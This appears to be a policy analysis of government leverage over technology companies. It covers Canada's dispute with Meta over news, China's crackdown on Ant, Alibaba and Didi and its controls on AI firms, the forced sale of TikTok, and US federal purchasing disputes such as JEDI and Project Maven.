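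Canada is far more exposed to American tariffs than Australia is. The US imported about US$410 billion of Canadian goods in 2024, so a tariff increase of one percentage point would come to about US$4.1 billion a year, more than 50 times what Google pays Canadian publishers. The US imported only about US$17 billion of Australian goods, so the same increase would come to less than the levy's expected yield. A 100% tariff would hurt either country badly, but the US can put serious pressure on Canada by threatening a much smaller one.

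Canada gave way in June 2025, dropping its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Meta now hopes for a similar result with the Online News Act. Its Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, told Politico in November 2026 that trade talks would "very likely" settle the dispute. Heer (2026) quotes her in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* and thinks that telling a reporter this was itself a pressure tactic.

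Politico then reported, citing one unnamed official, that the two sides had been close to a deal before Canada ended the trade talks in August. According to The Canadian Press' summary of the report in *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and funded two jobs at the organisation that distributes Google's money, in return for an exemption from the Act. The culture minister, Marc Miller, called the discussions confidential, and the head of a Canadian publishers' association doubts that the official knew about the trade talks.

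On 2 December the union Unifor urged Miller to reject any deal that brings in less than Google's C$100 million a year (Unifor, *Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026). Some publishers may want the deal anyway, because it would restore their audience on Facebook and Instagram. But if Meta gets an exemption without a fixed payment, Google will have little reason to agree to another C$100 million a year when its arrangement expires in 2029.

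## China's campaign against its internet companies

When the Chinese government began its campaign against the country's internet companies in late 2020, they lacked the two options Meta had in responding to Canada's law. Meta could block news in Canada, but the Chinese companies earned most of their revenue in China. Meta could also ask Washington for help, while the Chinese companies' home government was making the demands. They had a legal right to challenge penalties in court, but none of the largest platforms used it, and Chinese courts answer to the same Communist Party as the regulators.

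In the compliance model, weak courts raise p. If a government is 60% likely to act, p is close to 60% when courts almost never intervene, but it would be 30% if they struck down half of the government's actions.

### Ant's halted share sale

Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, had become a large online lender. It planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, after a $35 billion share sale that would have been the largest ever. At about $310 billion, Ant would have been worth more than any of China's four big state banks (McGregor 2020, *China's markets welcome homegrown tech*). Jack Ma controlled Ant and had co-founded the online retailer Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant.

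On 24 October Ma gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of a "pawnshop" mentality and criticising financial regulation. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned him to a joint meeting, which Fortune (2020) called rare. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) gives changes in financial technology regulation and the regulators' summons itself as reasons why Ant might no longer qualify. Ant then suspended its Hong Kong listing too. Two days later Ant refunded its Shanghai investors. The exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) describes the refund as a decision by Ant and its underwriters that the exchange "respects and supports".

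Alibaba's New York shares fell 8% on the day of the halt, which cut its market value by almost $70 billion before any agency had accused it of an offence.

In December the central bank published a list of changes it expected of Ant, including returning to its origins in payments and holding enough capital to back its lending. Chinese officials call such demands "rectification". When they are published, the company finds it harder to bargain over them privately, and its competitors learn what to fix before regulators ask. Ant spent more than two years restructuring. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and that July regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7 billion yuan. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

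### Alibaba's fine

In December 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition regulator, opened an investigation into Alibaba for forbidding merchants to sell on rival sites. SAMR announced its decision 107 days later, on 10 April 2021. By comparison, the American search case against Google took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies.

Chinese law allowed a fine of 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales. SAMR fined Alibaba 4% of its 2019 sales in China, which were 455.7 billion yuan, so the fine came to 18.2 billion yuan, or $2.8 billion (CMS's *SAMR Imposed Record Fine on Alibaba for Abuse of Dominant Position* (2021)). The law allowed anything from 4.6 billion to 45.6 billion yuan, so SAMR had discretion over most of the amount. The fine was three times China's previous antitrust record, the 2015 fine on the American chipmaker Qualcomm. It was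 40% of the legal maximum, while the European Commission's fines under the Digital Markets Act have all been below 2% of the maximum under that law.

Alibaba accepted the penalty "with sincerity" and praised the regulators' "thoughtful and normative expectations", according to Caixin Global (2021). Its executives said neither the fine nor the end of exclusivity would materially affect its e-commerce business. Its New York shares rose 9% on the first trading day after the penalty, which suggests investors had expected worse. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* notes that SAMR also sent the company a letter of "administrative guidance" whose instructions went further than the decision. Alibaba had to report on its compliance for several years.

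Three days after the decision against Alibaba, the internet regulator, the tax authority and SAMR called in 34 internet companies. The agencies told the companies to learn from the case and correct their own conduct within a month. SAMR then published the companies' promises to obey the law.

### Didi and foreign listings

The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after officials had warned it to wait. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, announced a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In mid-July officials from seven agencies, including the police, the state security ministry and the tax authority, moved into Didi's offices. By the time Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, its shares had fallen more than 80% from their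 listing price.

The CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in July 2022, and its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each. It listed 16 violations, such as collecting almost 12 million screenshots from users' phones. In a statement translated by Webster (2022) in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses*, the CAC also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and of handling data in ways that harmed national security, but did not disclose the details.

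Unlike SAMR in the Alibaba case, the CAC did not publish how it calculated Didi's fine. According to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022), the fine was more than 4% of annual revenue, close to the 5% maximum in China's privacy law. That law took effect in November 2021, four months after the review began. The CAC justified applying it by treating the violations as a single course of conduct that had lasted seven years and was still going on.

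Didi was worth roughly $70 billion at its listing price, so an 80% fall cost investors about $56 billion, more than 40 times the fine. The government also turned its warning to Didi into a general rule. Since February 2022, any platform holding personal data on more than a million users has had to pass a cybersecurity review before listing abroad. China has about a billion internet users, so the rule covers nearly every platform large enough to want a foreign listing.

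### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state holding with much larger rights than its size implies. In January 2023, a fund set up by the CAC bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser, according to The Irish Times (2023). The subsidiary appointed a new director with the same name as a mid-level CAC official. In 2016, China's media regulator had advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content.

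The clearest known example is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A CAC-linked fund bought 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary and could name one of the subsidiary's three directors. AsiaFundManagers reports that the director, Wu Shugang, has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the distribution of profits, and some control over content. ByteDance has said that the stake does not affect its business outside China, but American politicians cited it in arguing for a forced sale of TikTok.

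A government-appointed director hears about a decision before the company makes it and can object in private, whereas an agency has to identify a violation, usually after the event, before it can fine the company. These directors' rights differ between companies and are often unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much the directors use them. A GW Law brief describes the arrangement as control "or at least the option of it".

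### Results, costs and the easing from 2023

The campaign changed how the companies did business. Alibaba stopped demanding exclusivity from merchants. In 2021, Tencent began letting users of its messaging app, WeChat, open links to rival shopping sites. In 2024, Alibaba's main shopping site started accepting WeChat's payment service. Smaller merchants and competing platforms had wanted these changes for years.

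Companies also pledged money that no law required them to give. In 2021 Tencent committed 100 billion yuan to social causes, and Alibaba promised the same amount by 2025 for "common prosperity", President Xi Jinping's slogan for reducing inequality. Alibaba's pledge was more than five times its fine, but it included spending on technology and support for small businesses, some of which Alibaba would probably have paid for anyway.

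The costs are harder to measure. Alibaba's New York shares fell by about 80% between October 2020 and October 2022, but China's Covid lockdowns, rising American interest rates and new competitors also contributed. Meta's shares fell by about three quarters between September 2021 and November 2022, though it faced no such campaign. The one-day losses after the Ant and Didi announcements are better evidence of what the campaign itself cost, but they don't capture any effect that built up slowly.

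Total venture investment in China reached a record in 2021, as investors moved from consumer internet companies to fields the government favoured, such as semiconductors, but it fell sharply the following year. The Financial Times, using figures from the data company IT Juzi, reported that the number of new Chinese start-ups dropped from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The true fall must be smaller, because such databases often add a company only when it raises money. The decline also began before the campaign did. A 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Ke Rong and colleagues on China's 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms is more useful because it focuses on the affected industries. It found that fewer new firms entered them and investment declined. If so, rules meant to protect small competitors may also have discouraged people from starting them, perhaps because investors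 had often counted on selling young companies to Alibaba or Tencent.

Even a government that no court restrains has to consider how its threats affect jobs and growth. In 2022 China's economy grew by only 3%, and almost a fifth of young people looking for work in cities could not find it. In January 2023 a senior central bank official said that the clean-up of 14 platforms' financial businesses was largely complete, and the CAC let Didi register new users again. The Business of Fashion reported that month that the central bank was also studying ways to support technology companies.

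The companies did not regain their pre-2020 position when the campaign eased. The state fund took its stake in the Alibaba subsidiary that same month, and Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* presents such stakes as a replacement for the harsher methods.

### Why the government acted

Financial risk explains the Ant case well. By mid-2020 Ant had arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans, and banks or other investors had supplied about 98% of the money. Ant earned fees, while they would bear most of the losses. On the day regulators summoned Ma, they published draft rules that would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Applied to all of Ant's loans, the rule would have raised its own share from about 42 billion yuan to 630 billion. Anyone who bought Ant's shares that week would have been investing in a business about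 to become much less profitable.

However, the securities regulator had approved the Shanghai listing on 21 October, when Ant's way of lending was already well known. Financial risk also has little to do with Alibaba's treatment of merchants or Didi's collection of screenshots.

Competition policy fits the Alibaba case best. Exclusivity harmed merchants and rivals, and a European or American regulator might have objected to it too. But the practice was long-standing, and China had had an antitrust law since 2008. SAMR did not publish rules stating that the practice was illegal until February 2021, two months after it opened the case, according to DW. Concern about competition does not explain why SAMR waited so long to act.

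The third explanation is that the Party wanted to bring powerful private companies under its control. Regulators halted Ant's listing days after Ma attacked state-dominated banking (The China Project, *Ant Group IPO suspended after Jack Ma criticizes regulators*, 2020). The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed officials, reported that Xi had made the decision himself. The CAC's complaint that Didi pretended to obey also fits this explanation, as do golden shares with rights over content. But the government did not target only its critics. In October 2021 SAMR also fined the food delivery company Meituan over exclusive contracts much like Alibaba's.

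Political control explains the timing and breadth of the campaign better than financial risk or competition, though those two motives explain many of the specific demands. In *High Wire* (2024), the law scholar Angela Zhang gives another reason why so many agencies acted at once. Regulators had long hesitated to confront well-connected companies, but once the leadership signalled its approval, each agency had an incentive to show zeal. On this view, the campaign did not need an overall plan, and it was hard for anyone to stop it from going too far.

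### Controls on AI companies

The government now wants Chinese AI companies to compete with American ones, but it uses several of the same tools on them that it used on internet companies. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. The CAC had approved 346 services by the end of March 2025. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions on forbidden subjects. Registration gives the CAC leverage over chatbot companies similar to the American communications regulator's leverage over radio stations, because a company that loses its permission loses its Chinese users.

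The CAC can also build cases against AI developers like the one it built against Didi. According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, it was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026 after Anthropic alleged that they had routed sensitive user data to its Claude models. Stan (2026) notes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba was not the focus, although Anthropic had described a larger operation there.

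The government can also put pressure on companies through their staff. Since early 2026 some leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives needed approval too, even for short trips (InternetUA, *Fearing technology leaks, China restricts specialists from leaving the country*, 2026). The restriction is not a general ban, and it is unclear how many families it affects. But rules in force since 15 September let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export control rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security (Huang, *Afraid they will all run to America?*, 2026).

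China blocked the sale of Manus, a maker of AI agents, even though the company had moved abroad. Manus was founded in Beijing, moved its office to Singapore in July 2025 and agreed in December to a $2 billion sale to Meta. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would close its operations in China. The Financial Times reported that in March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing and told them they could not leave the country. On 27 April the agency prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement (Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026)). Meta said the deal complied with the law, but by August Manus was returning to independent operation, according to China Daily (2026).

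Manus moved its whole business out of China, but its founders were still Chinese citizens and went back when the government called them. Bloomberg concluded that China's travel limits may make specialists with global ambitions choose between staying at home and going abroad early in their careers. If many leave, China will lose some of the talent it is trying to keep.

### Support and control from the same instruments

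On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. A large model would be covered if it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, had more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or performed among the world's top ten, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The proposal would also ban exports of any model trained on what the state classes as "core data".

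The October draft is milder than it might have been. In July officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and others about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would let companies serve foreigners through apps, websites and programming interfaces, which keep the model under the companies' control. A Chinese company would need a licence for a foreign customer to install a restricted model on the customer's own servers.

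Models that anyone can download are the hardest for the state to control, because nobody can recall them once they are published. The ministry promises nearly immediate, automatic licences for open-source releases and says it wants to encourage them, according to *Commerce ministry explains the revised export catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026). But companies must still apply, so officials learn of a release in advance and could make approval less automatic later. Registration was compulsory from the day of the announcement, before the public consultation was complete. Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The announcement presented these rights as a benefit, though neither company had needed permission a week earlier.

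In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, where the United States restricts the sale of better ones, the Financial Times reported. Local governments were also cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used foreign ones. A company that relies on the cheaper power has more to lose by going back to Nvidia, so the subsidy also works as a threat.

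Complying with a government request can set a company back. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but persistent technical problems delayed the release and forced DeepSeek to use Nvidia chips for training. The government had to tolerate the switch, because insisting on Huawei chips would have damaged one of the companies it most wants to succeed. Even in China, a leading AI developer has some leverage over the government because it is hard to replace.

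Not every instrument both supports and controls companies. A travel ban gives a company nothing, and most research grants don't give the state a board seat. Legislation may combine support and control more openly. The government put a general AI law on its agenda in 2023 but has moved slowly on it, amending existing laws in the meantime. One article of the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, both promises state support for AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks.

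## The forced sale of TikTok

In April 2024 the US Congress gave ByteDance nine months to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the app stores and hosting companies that kept the app running. China could also block a sale, because ByteDance needed an export licence to transfer the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos. ByteDance had to satisfy two governments with opposing demands, and it did not complete a deal until January 2026.

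American officials worried that China could obtain the data TikTok collected on about 170 million Americans, because Chinese law requires ByteDance to help the state's intelligence services. They also worried that China might get ByteDance to promote or bury videos without anyone noticing. Trump first tried to ban the app and force a sale in August 2020, but judges found that the ban exceeded his emergency powers, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). ByteDance then spent two years negotiating a security agreement with the Biden administration, which decided that the company's offer did not go far enough.

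### How the law works

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118-50* (2024) forbids app stores to offer or update TikTok in the United States and forbids hosting companies to run it for American users. It does not penalise ByteDance for refusing to sell or bar anyone from using the app. The ban was to start after 270 days, on 19 January 2025, unless ByteDance had completed a "qualified divestiture".

The president decides whether a sale qualifies. Chinese owners must hold less than 20% of the business and must not control it in any other way. The American business may not keep any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. The president could postpone the ban once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that ByteDance had made significant progress and that binding agreements for a sale were in place.

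An app store or hosting company that breaks the ban can owe up to $5,000 for each American who uses or updates the app as a result. The law requires the attorney general to investigate possible violations and seek penalties for any found.

### Why Apple, Google and Oracle had more to fear

Apple and Google run the stores from which nearly all Americans install TikTok, and Oracle hosted its American data. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users, about twice Alphabet's revenue in 2025. Each company would owe penalties only for the users it had served. If half of them had iPhones, Apple's maximum would be $425 billion, more than four times its profit in 2024.

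A court would probably have set a penalty far below the maximum, but Apple had little reason to take the risk. If it earned a hypothetical $1 billion a year from TikTok, even a 0.24% chance of paying the maximum would have made dropping the app the better choice.

The law's only fine for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was for refusing to give users copies of their data before the ban. It could reach $500 per user, or $85 billion in total. TikTok could avoid the fine by handing over the data, so ByteDance could have refused to sell indefinitely without owing one. But its suppliers would have run up liability from the first day if they had kept serving TikTok. ByteDance still stood to lose its American business, but only because its suppliers had such a strong reason to obey.

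Sheriff Dart used the same kind of chokepoint when he wrote to Visa and Mastercard about Backpage. Dart had no authority to punish the card companies, but Congress put the penalty in a statute that TikTok could challenge in court.

### TikTok v. Garland

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. They said ByteDance could not complete a sale in 270 days, so the law amounted to a ban on both a platform where millions of people spoke and TikTok's own choices about which videos to show. The government did not dispute that a sale in that time was commercially infeasible. An appeals court upheld the law in December 2024. President-elect Trump asked the Supreme Court to delay the ban, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The justices upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case, and did not mention his request.

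The outcome depended heavily on which test the Court applied. Under strict scrutiny, which normally applies when a law targets speech for its content, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that the law targeted Chinese control of TikTok regardless of what the videos said, and that TikTok could not have avoided the law by showing different videos.

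The U.S. Supreme Court then relied on the danger to users' data. The government feared that China could use the data to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies. TikTok replied that this was unlikely because China had better ways to get such information. The justices deferred to Congress's prediction and did not require proof that China had already taken any data. TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules or the security agreement it had offered, but a law can pass intermediate scrutiny even if a milder one would have been enough.

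The government's other aim, preventing covert manipulation of what people see, was harder to describe as unrelated to content. The Court avoided this problem by finding that Congress would have passed the law because of its concerns about data alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that the Court had not endorsed the other aim, writing that "[o]ne man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would probably survive a stricter test.

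### A year without enforcement

TikTok shut down its American service on the evening of 18 January, hours before the ban began. It came back the next day after Trump, who had not yet taken office, promised that its suppliers would face no liability. But Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores. On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He could not use the law's 90-day extension because ByteDance had signed no binding agreement to sell.

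Letters in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025) show that this order was not enough for Apple and Google. The department wrote to Apple on 30 January that it would not enforce the law. Apple wrote back on 8 February, and Google followed on 10 February. On 11 February Attorney General Pam Bondi told both companies that the department was also "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period of the delay. They restored TikTok on 13 February. Lawfare lists ten companies that received letters, including Amazon, Microsoft and T-Mobile.

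Trump postponed enforcement four more times. The last order, in September 2025, ran until 23 January 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). The law went unenforced for just over a year, about four times as long as the single extension it allowed.

Bondi defended the delays by citing Article II, which makes the president responsible for national security and foreign policy. Trump had determined that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with those duties, and Bondi read the law as leaving his powers intact. To justify the waivers, she cited her authority over all federal litigation, including the power to make settlements that limit what later officials can do.

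Every administration leaves some violations unpunished, and a shutdown would have cut off 170 million people from TikTok while talks on a sale continued. But Bondi's theory would let a president suspend almost any law that touches foreign affairs, and the Supreme Court had upheld the TikTok law three days before Trump's first order. The February waivers also covered almost eight weeks still to come, whereas settlements usually resolve disputes about past conduct.

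Critics say the companies were still breaking the law and depended on the president to protect them. AppleInsider wrote that Apple restored the app because Attorney General Bondi said she would not enforce the law, "not because it was legal". The government normally has five years to seek civil penalties, so an administration taking office in January 2029 could still seek them and argue that Bondi had no power to waive the claims. Each waiver also expired with the postponement then in effect, so the companies needed a new one every few months.

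The letters were inconsistent. In April 2025 Apple and Google received new waivers, but the letters to Oracle and Amazon did not include one. Microsoft's letter also lacked a waiver, and Bondi sent a second version three days later that included it. A March letter to the data centre company Digital Realty waived the government's claims against Amazon, apparently because someone had copied the text from Amazon's letter.

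The companies would have a good defence if a later administration sued, since courts are reluctant to punish people for relying on official assurances. But even a 0.1% chance of a $425 billion penalty is an expected loss of $425 million. Officials could exploit the companies' fear of such a penalty without mentioning it. When the Justice Department demanded in October 2025 that Apple remove the ICEBlock app, Apple was still relying on the department not to enforce the TikTok law against it. No public evidence connects the demand to the TikTok case.

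Each delay made another more likely, so ByteDance had less reason to fear the ban and could hold out for better terms.

### China's hold over the algorithm

In August 2020, three weeks after Trump's first order against TikTok, China added personalised recommendation technology to its export control list. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's approval to sell its algorithm to an American buyer.

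China used this power in April 2025. News agencies reported that a deal to separate TikTok's American business was nearly complete when Trump announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods. ByteDance then told the White House that China would not approve the deal until the two governments negotiated over trade. A week before the announcement, Trump had said he might lower tariffs to get a TikTok deal.

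China could wait because a ban would have done its government little harm, even though ByteDance would have lost a valuable business. Trump would have had to take a popular app away from his own voters. In September 2025 negotiators in Madrid agreed on a framework that, according to a Chinese official, included licensing the algorithm. ByteDance would still own the algorithm, as China wanted, although Congress had tried to rule out any cooperation on it after a sale.

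### The joint venture

The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last postponement ended. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15% of a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. According to TechInformed, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1% and ByteDance itself 19.9%, just below the legal limit. Other new investors own the remaining 5%.

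The venture has seven directors, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the venture is responsible for protecting American users' data, securing the algorithm and moderating content. Oracle stores the data and the algorithm in its cloud. The venture is supposed to retrain the algorithm on American data and check ByteDance's source code for manipulation. ByteDance's own companies kept the advertising and online shopping businesses, which bring in most of the money.

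Fortune (2026) points out that the arrangement largely follows Project Texas, ByteDance's earlier plan to store American data in the US with Oracle, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code. The main difference is who owns the business. The new ownership should reduce the danger the Supreme Court relied on, which was ByteDance's access to the data. It does much less to prevent manipulation, because the venture still depends on code written by ByteDance and on its own ability to find anything hidden in that code.

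Vice President JD Vance valued TikTok's American business at $14 billion, while many analysts had put it at $35 billion to $50 billion. Fortune (2025) concluded that ByteDance would accept the lower price only if licensing fees gave it a large share of future revenue.

The government is also taking money from the deal. In September 2025 the administration asked the investors for a payment in the "low billions", which one person involved in the talks said they saw as a finder's fee (OPB's *Trump’s TikTok deal payment criticized as ‘shakedown scheme’ by experts* (2025)). By March 2026 the expected total was about $10 billion (Bloomberg Law's *US to Receive $10 Billion Fee for TikTok Deal, WSJ Reports* (2026)). The investors had already paid $2.5 billion of it to the Treasury, according to TheWrap's *Trump Administration Poised to Pocket $10 Billion Fee for Brokering TikTok Deal*.

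The administration says Trump earned the fee for the country by keeping TikTok available and dealing with lawmakers' concerns. But the full fee would be 71% of the stated price, while investment banks usually earn around 1% or less on a deal this size. The 2024 law does not mention a fee. The investors had little reason to object. Even with the fee, they would pay $24 billion, well below the lowest of those estimates, though ByteDance's licensing fees explain part of the gap. They also needed the president's approval, because only he could declare that the sale qualified under the law.

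### What remains disputed

Trump declared in September 2025 that the proposed deal was a qualified divestiture. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat who had opposed the 2024 law as rushed, disagreed in a letter to Oracle, arguing that the algorithm licence is the kind of relationship Congress prohibited (Markey, 2026). He asked whether reviewers could find malicious code if China hid it in an urgent security patch, and how retraining the algorithm would prevent manipulation. He also complained that Oracle had refused to brief his staff on its role.

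The administration could reply that handing over a copy of the algorithm once is not cooperation in operating it. That defence is weaker if ByteDance keeps supplying updates. A court may never rule on this, since the law allows only 90 days to challenge a presidential determination, and that period ended in December 2025 if it began with Trump's order.

In July 2026, Justice Department lawyers concluded that federal agencies could allow TikTok on government devices again, although ByteDance still owned almost a fifth of the venture. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked them for deciding that the word "owned" no longer covered such a stake.

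Congress is also still examining the venture. Its security chief was due to testify before a House committee on 15 September (Rozen, 2026, *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*). But the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing The Information, reported that TikTok pulled out of an earlier session and that its representatives are now due at a public round table on 15 December. Members of the House's select committee on China plan to ask them whether China can still influence the algorithm.

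## Federal purchasing as leverage over technology suppliers

When the federal government is a company's customer, it can put pressure on the company without a new law. It can decide what to buy, choose which bidder wins a contract, write conditions into the contract, or bar a supplier from future work. By contrast, Congress had to pass a law to force the sale of TikTok.

The conditions that the government places on its purchases can also affect what other customers buy. A software company that sells roughly the same product to everyone may find it cheaper to meet the government's terms for all its customers than to maintain a separate version. A purchasing rule can then work like a general regulation, even though Congress has not passed a law imposing it.

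### Limits on the buyer

Since 1984 the Competition in Contracting Act has required agencies to hold open competitions for most contracts. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, or to the Court of Federal Claims. The court asks whether the agency followed the rules and had rational reasons for its choice. The bidder must also show that the agency's mistake hurt its chances. In a case over a Pentagon cloud contract, the Department of Justice argued that a company has no claim if a separate, lawful requirement made it ineligible anyway.

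An agency that wants to bar a company from federal work must normally give it notice and a chance to respond, and may bar it only to protect the government, not to punish the company. Agencies have much more freedom to stop buying from a company. They can decline to renew a contract. Standard terms also let them end one early "for convenience", paying for the work done but not for lost profits. A supplier can rarely overturn such a decision without proving bad faith.

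The Trump administration has proposed rewriting the federal purchasing rules on competition, terminations and protests, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*.

### The JEDI contract

In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It planned to choose a single supplier, though it guaranteed that company only $1 million of business. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, later described itself as the "consensus frontrunner". Oracle complained that the Pentagon had designed the contract for Amazon. Oracle lost at the Government Accountability Office, then in the Court of Federal Claims, and then on appeal in September 2020 (Bryson 2020).

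On 25 October 2019 the Pentagon awarded the contract to Microsoft. Amazon sued, claiming that President Trump had steered the contract away from the company to harm its founder, Jeff Bezos (Fortune, 2019). Trump had long criticised Bezos for owning The Washington Post. A former aide to Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote that Trump had told Mattis in 2018 to "screw Amazon" out of a chance to bid.

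The DoD Office of Inspector General investigated both sides' complaints. Its *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) concluded that using a single supplier was lawful and that the selection process followed the rules. It also found that a former official who went to work for Amazon had broken ethics rules.

The DoD Office of Inspector General could only partly answer Amazon's claim about Trump. The staff who evaluated the bids said that nobody had pressured them, and the White House did not know who most of them were. But Pentagon lawyers told several witnesses not to answer questions about contacts with the White House, citing a presidential privilege. The investigators therefore could not establish what Trump or his aides had said to the department's leaders. The investigators also did not assess whether Microsoft's bid was better than Amazon's.

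The evaluators' testimony is good evidence that nobody ordered them to reject Amazon. They also said Trump's public attacks had not affected them, but this is weaker evidence that he had no influence at all, because people don't always know what affects them.

Amazon got work on the JEDI contract halted in February 2020 without having to prove bias, because a judge found that the Pentagon had probably made a mistake in evaluating one part of Microsoft's bid. The Pentagon reevaluated the bids and chose Microsoft again that September. In April 2021 the court refused to dismiss Amazon's bias claim, according to PubKGroup's *COFC Denies Motion to Dismiss Amazon’s Presidential Bias Theory in JEDI Protest*. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Didn’t Waive Trump Bias Claim in $10B JEDI Contract Case* (2021) reports that the ruling settled only that Amazon had not given up the claim by raising it too late.

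The Pentagon had already told Congress that losing this motion could greatly lengthen the case (cited in SiliconANGLE, 2021). In July 2021 it cancelled JEDI. The Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract* attributes the decision to changed needs and advances in cloud technology. Both had changed over three years, but the warning to Congress suggests that the lawsuit mattered at least as much. No court decided whether Amazon lost the contract because of Trump's hostility.

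In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded JEDI's replacement, worth up to $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022), to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). The four companies compete for individual orders. The award came almost four and a half years after the first invitation to bid on JEDI. A protest gives a supplier strong leverage over the government because the government has to wait for something it needs while the court considers the case.

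### Google and Project Maven

A supplier can also refuse to sell. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, with Google as its main industry partner. Thousands of Google employees protested, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew its contract. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $137 billion that year, so Google had far more to lose if skilled engineers left than if it gave up the contract.

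*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), an opinion piece, describes how the data analytics company Palantir quickly took over the project after Google left. Palantir now owns the Maven Smart System, a command platform used in targeting, and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development. Although the Pentagon replaced Google easily, it became dependent on Palantir.

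Google later returned to military work. It won a share of JEDI's replacement, then in February 2025 dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That December the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff, and in April 2026 The Guardian reported a deal for classified work. There is no public evidence that a government threat brought Google back. Its rivals were winning the business, and its managers had become less willing to give in to staff. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with Israel.

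The government also depends heavily on the companies that run its cloud systems. When the Department of Defense cancelled its JEDI cloud contract, it said its research showed that only Microsoft and Amazon could meet its needs. It later found that Google and Oracle could too, but having four approved suppliers does not make it easy to switch between them. Toh and Mullins cite a Navy system that could not be moved off Microsoft's Azure cloud without being rebuilt. They want the government to regain the expertise to run more of its own AI infrastructure, and accept that this would be expensive at first.

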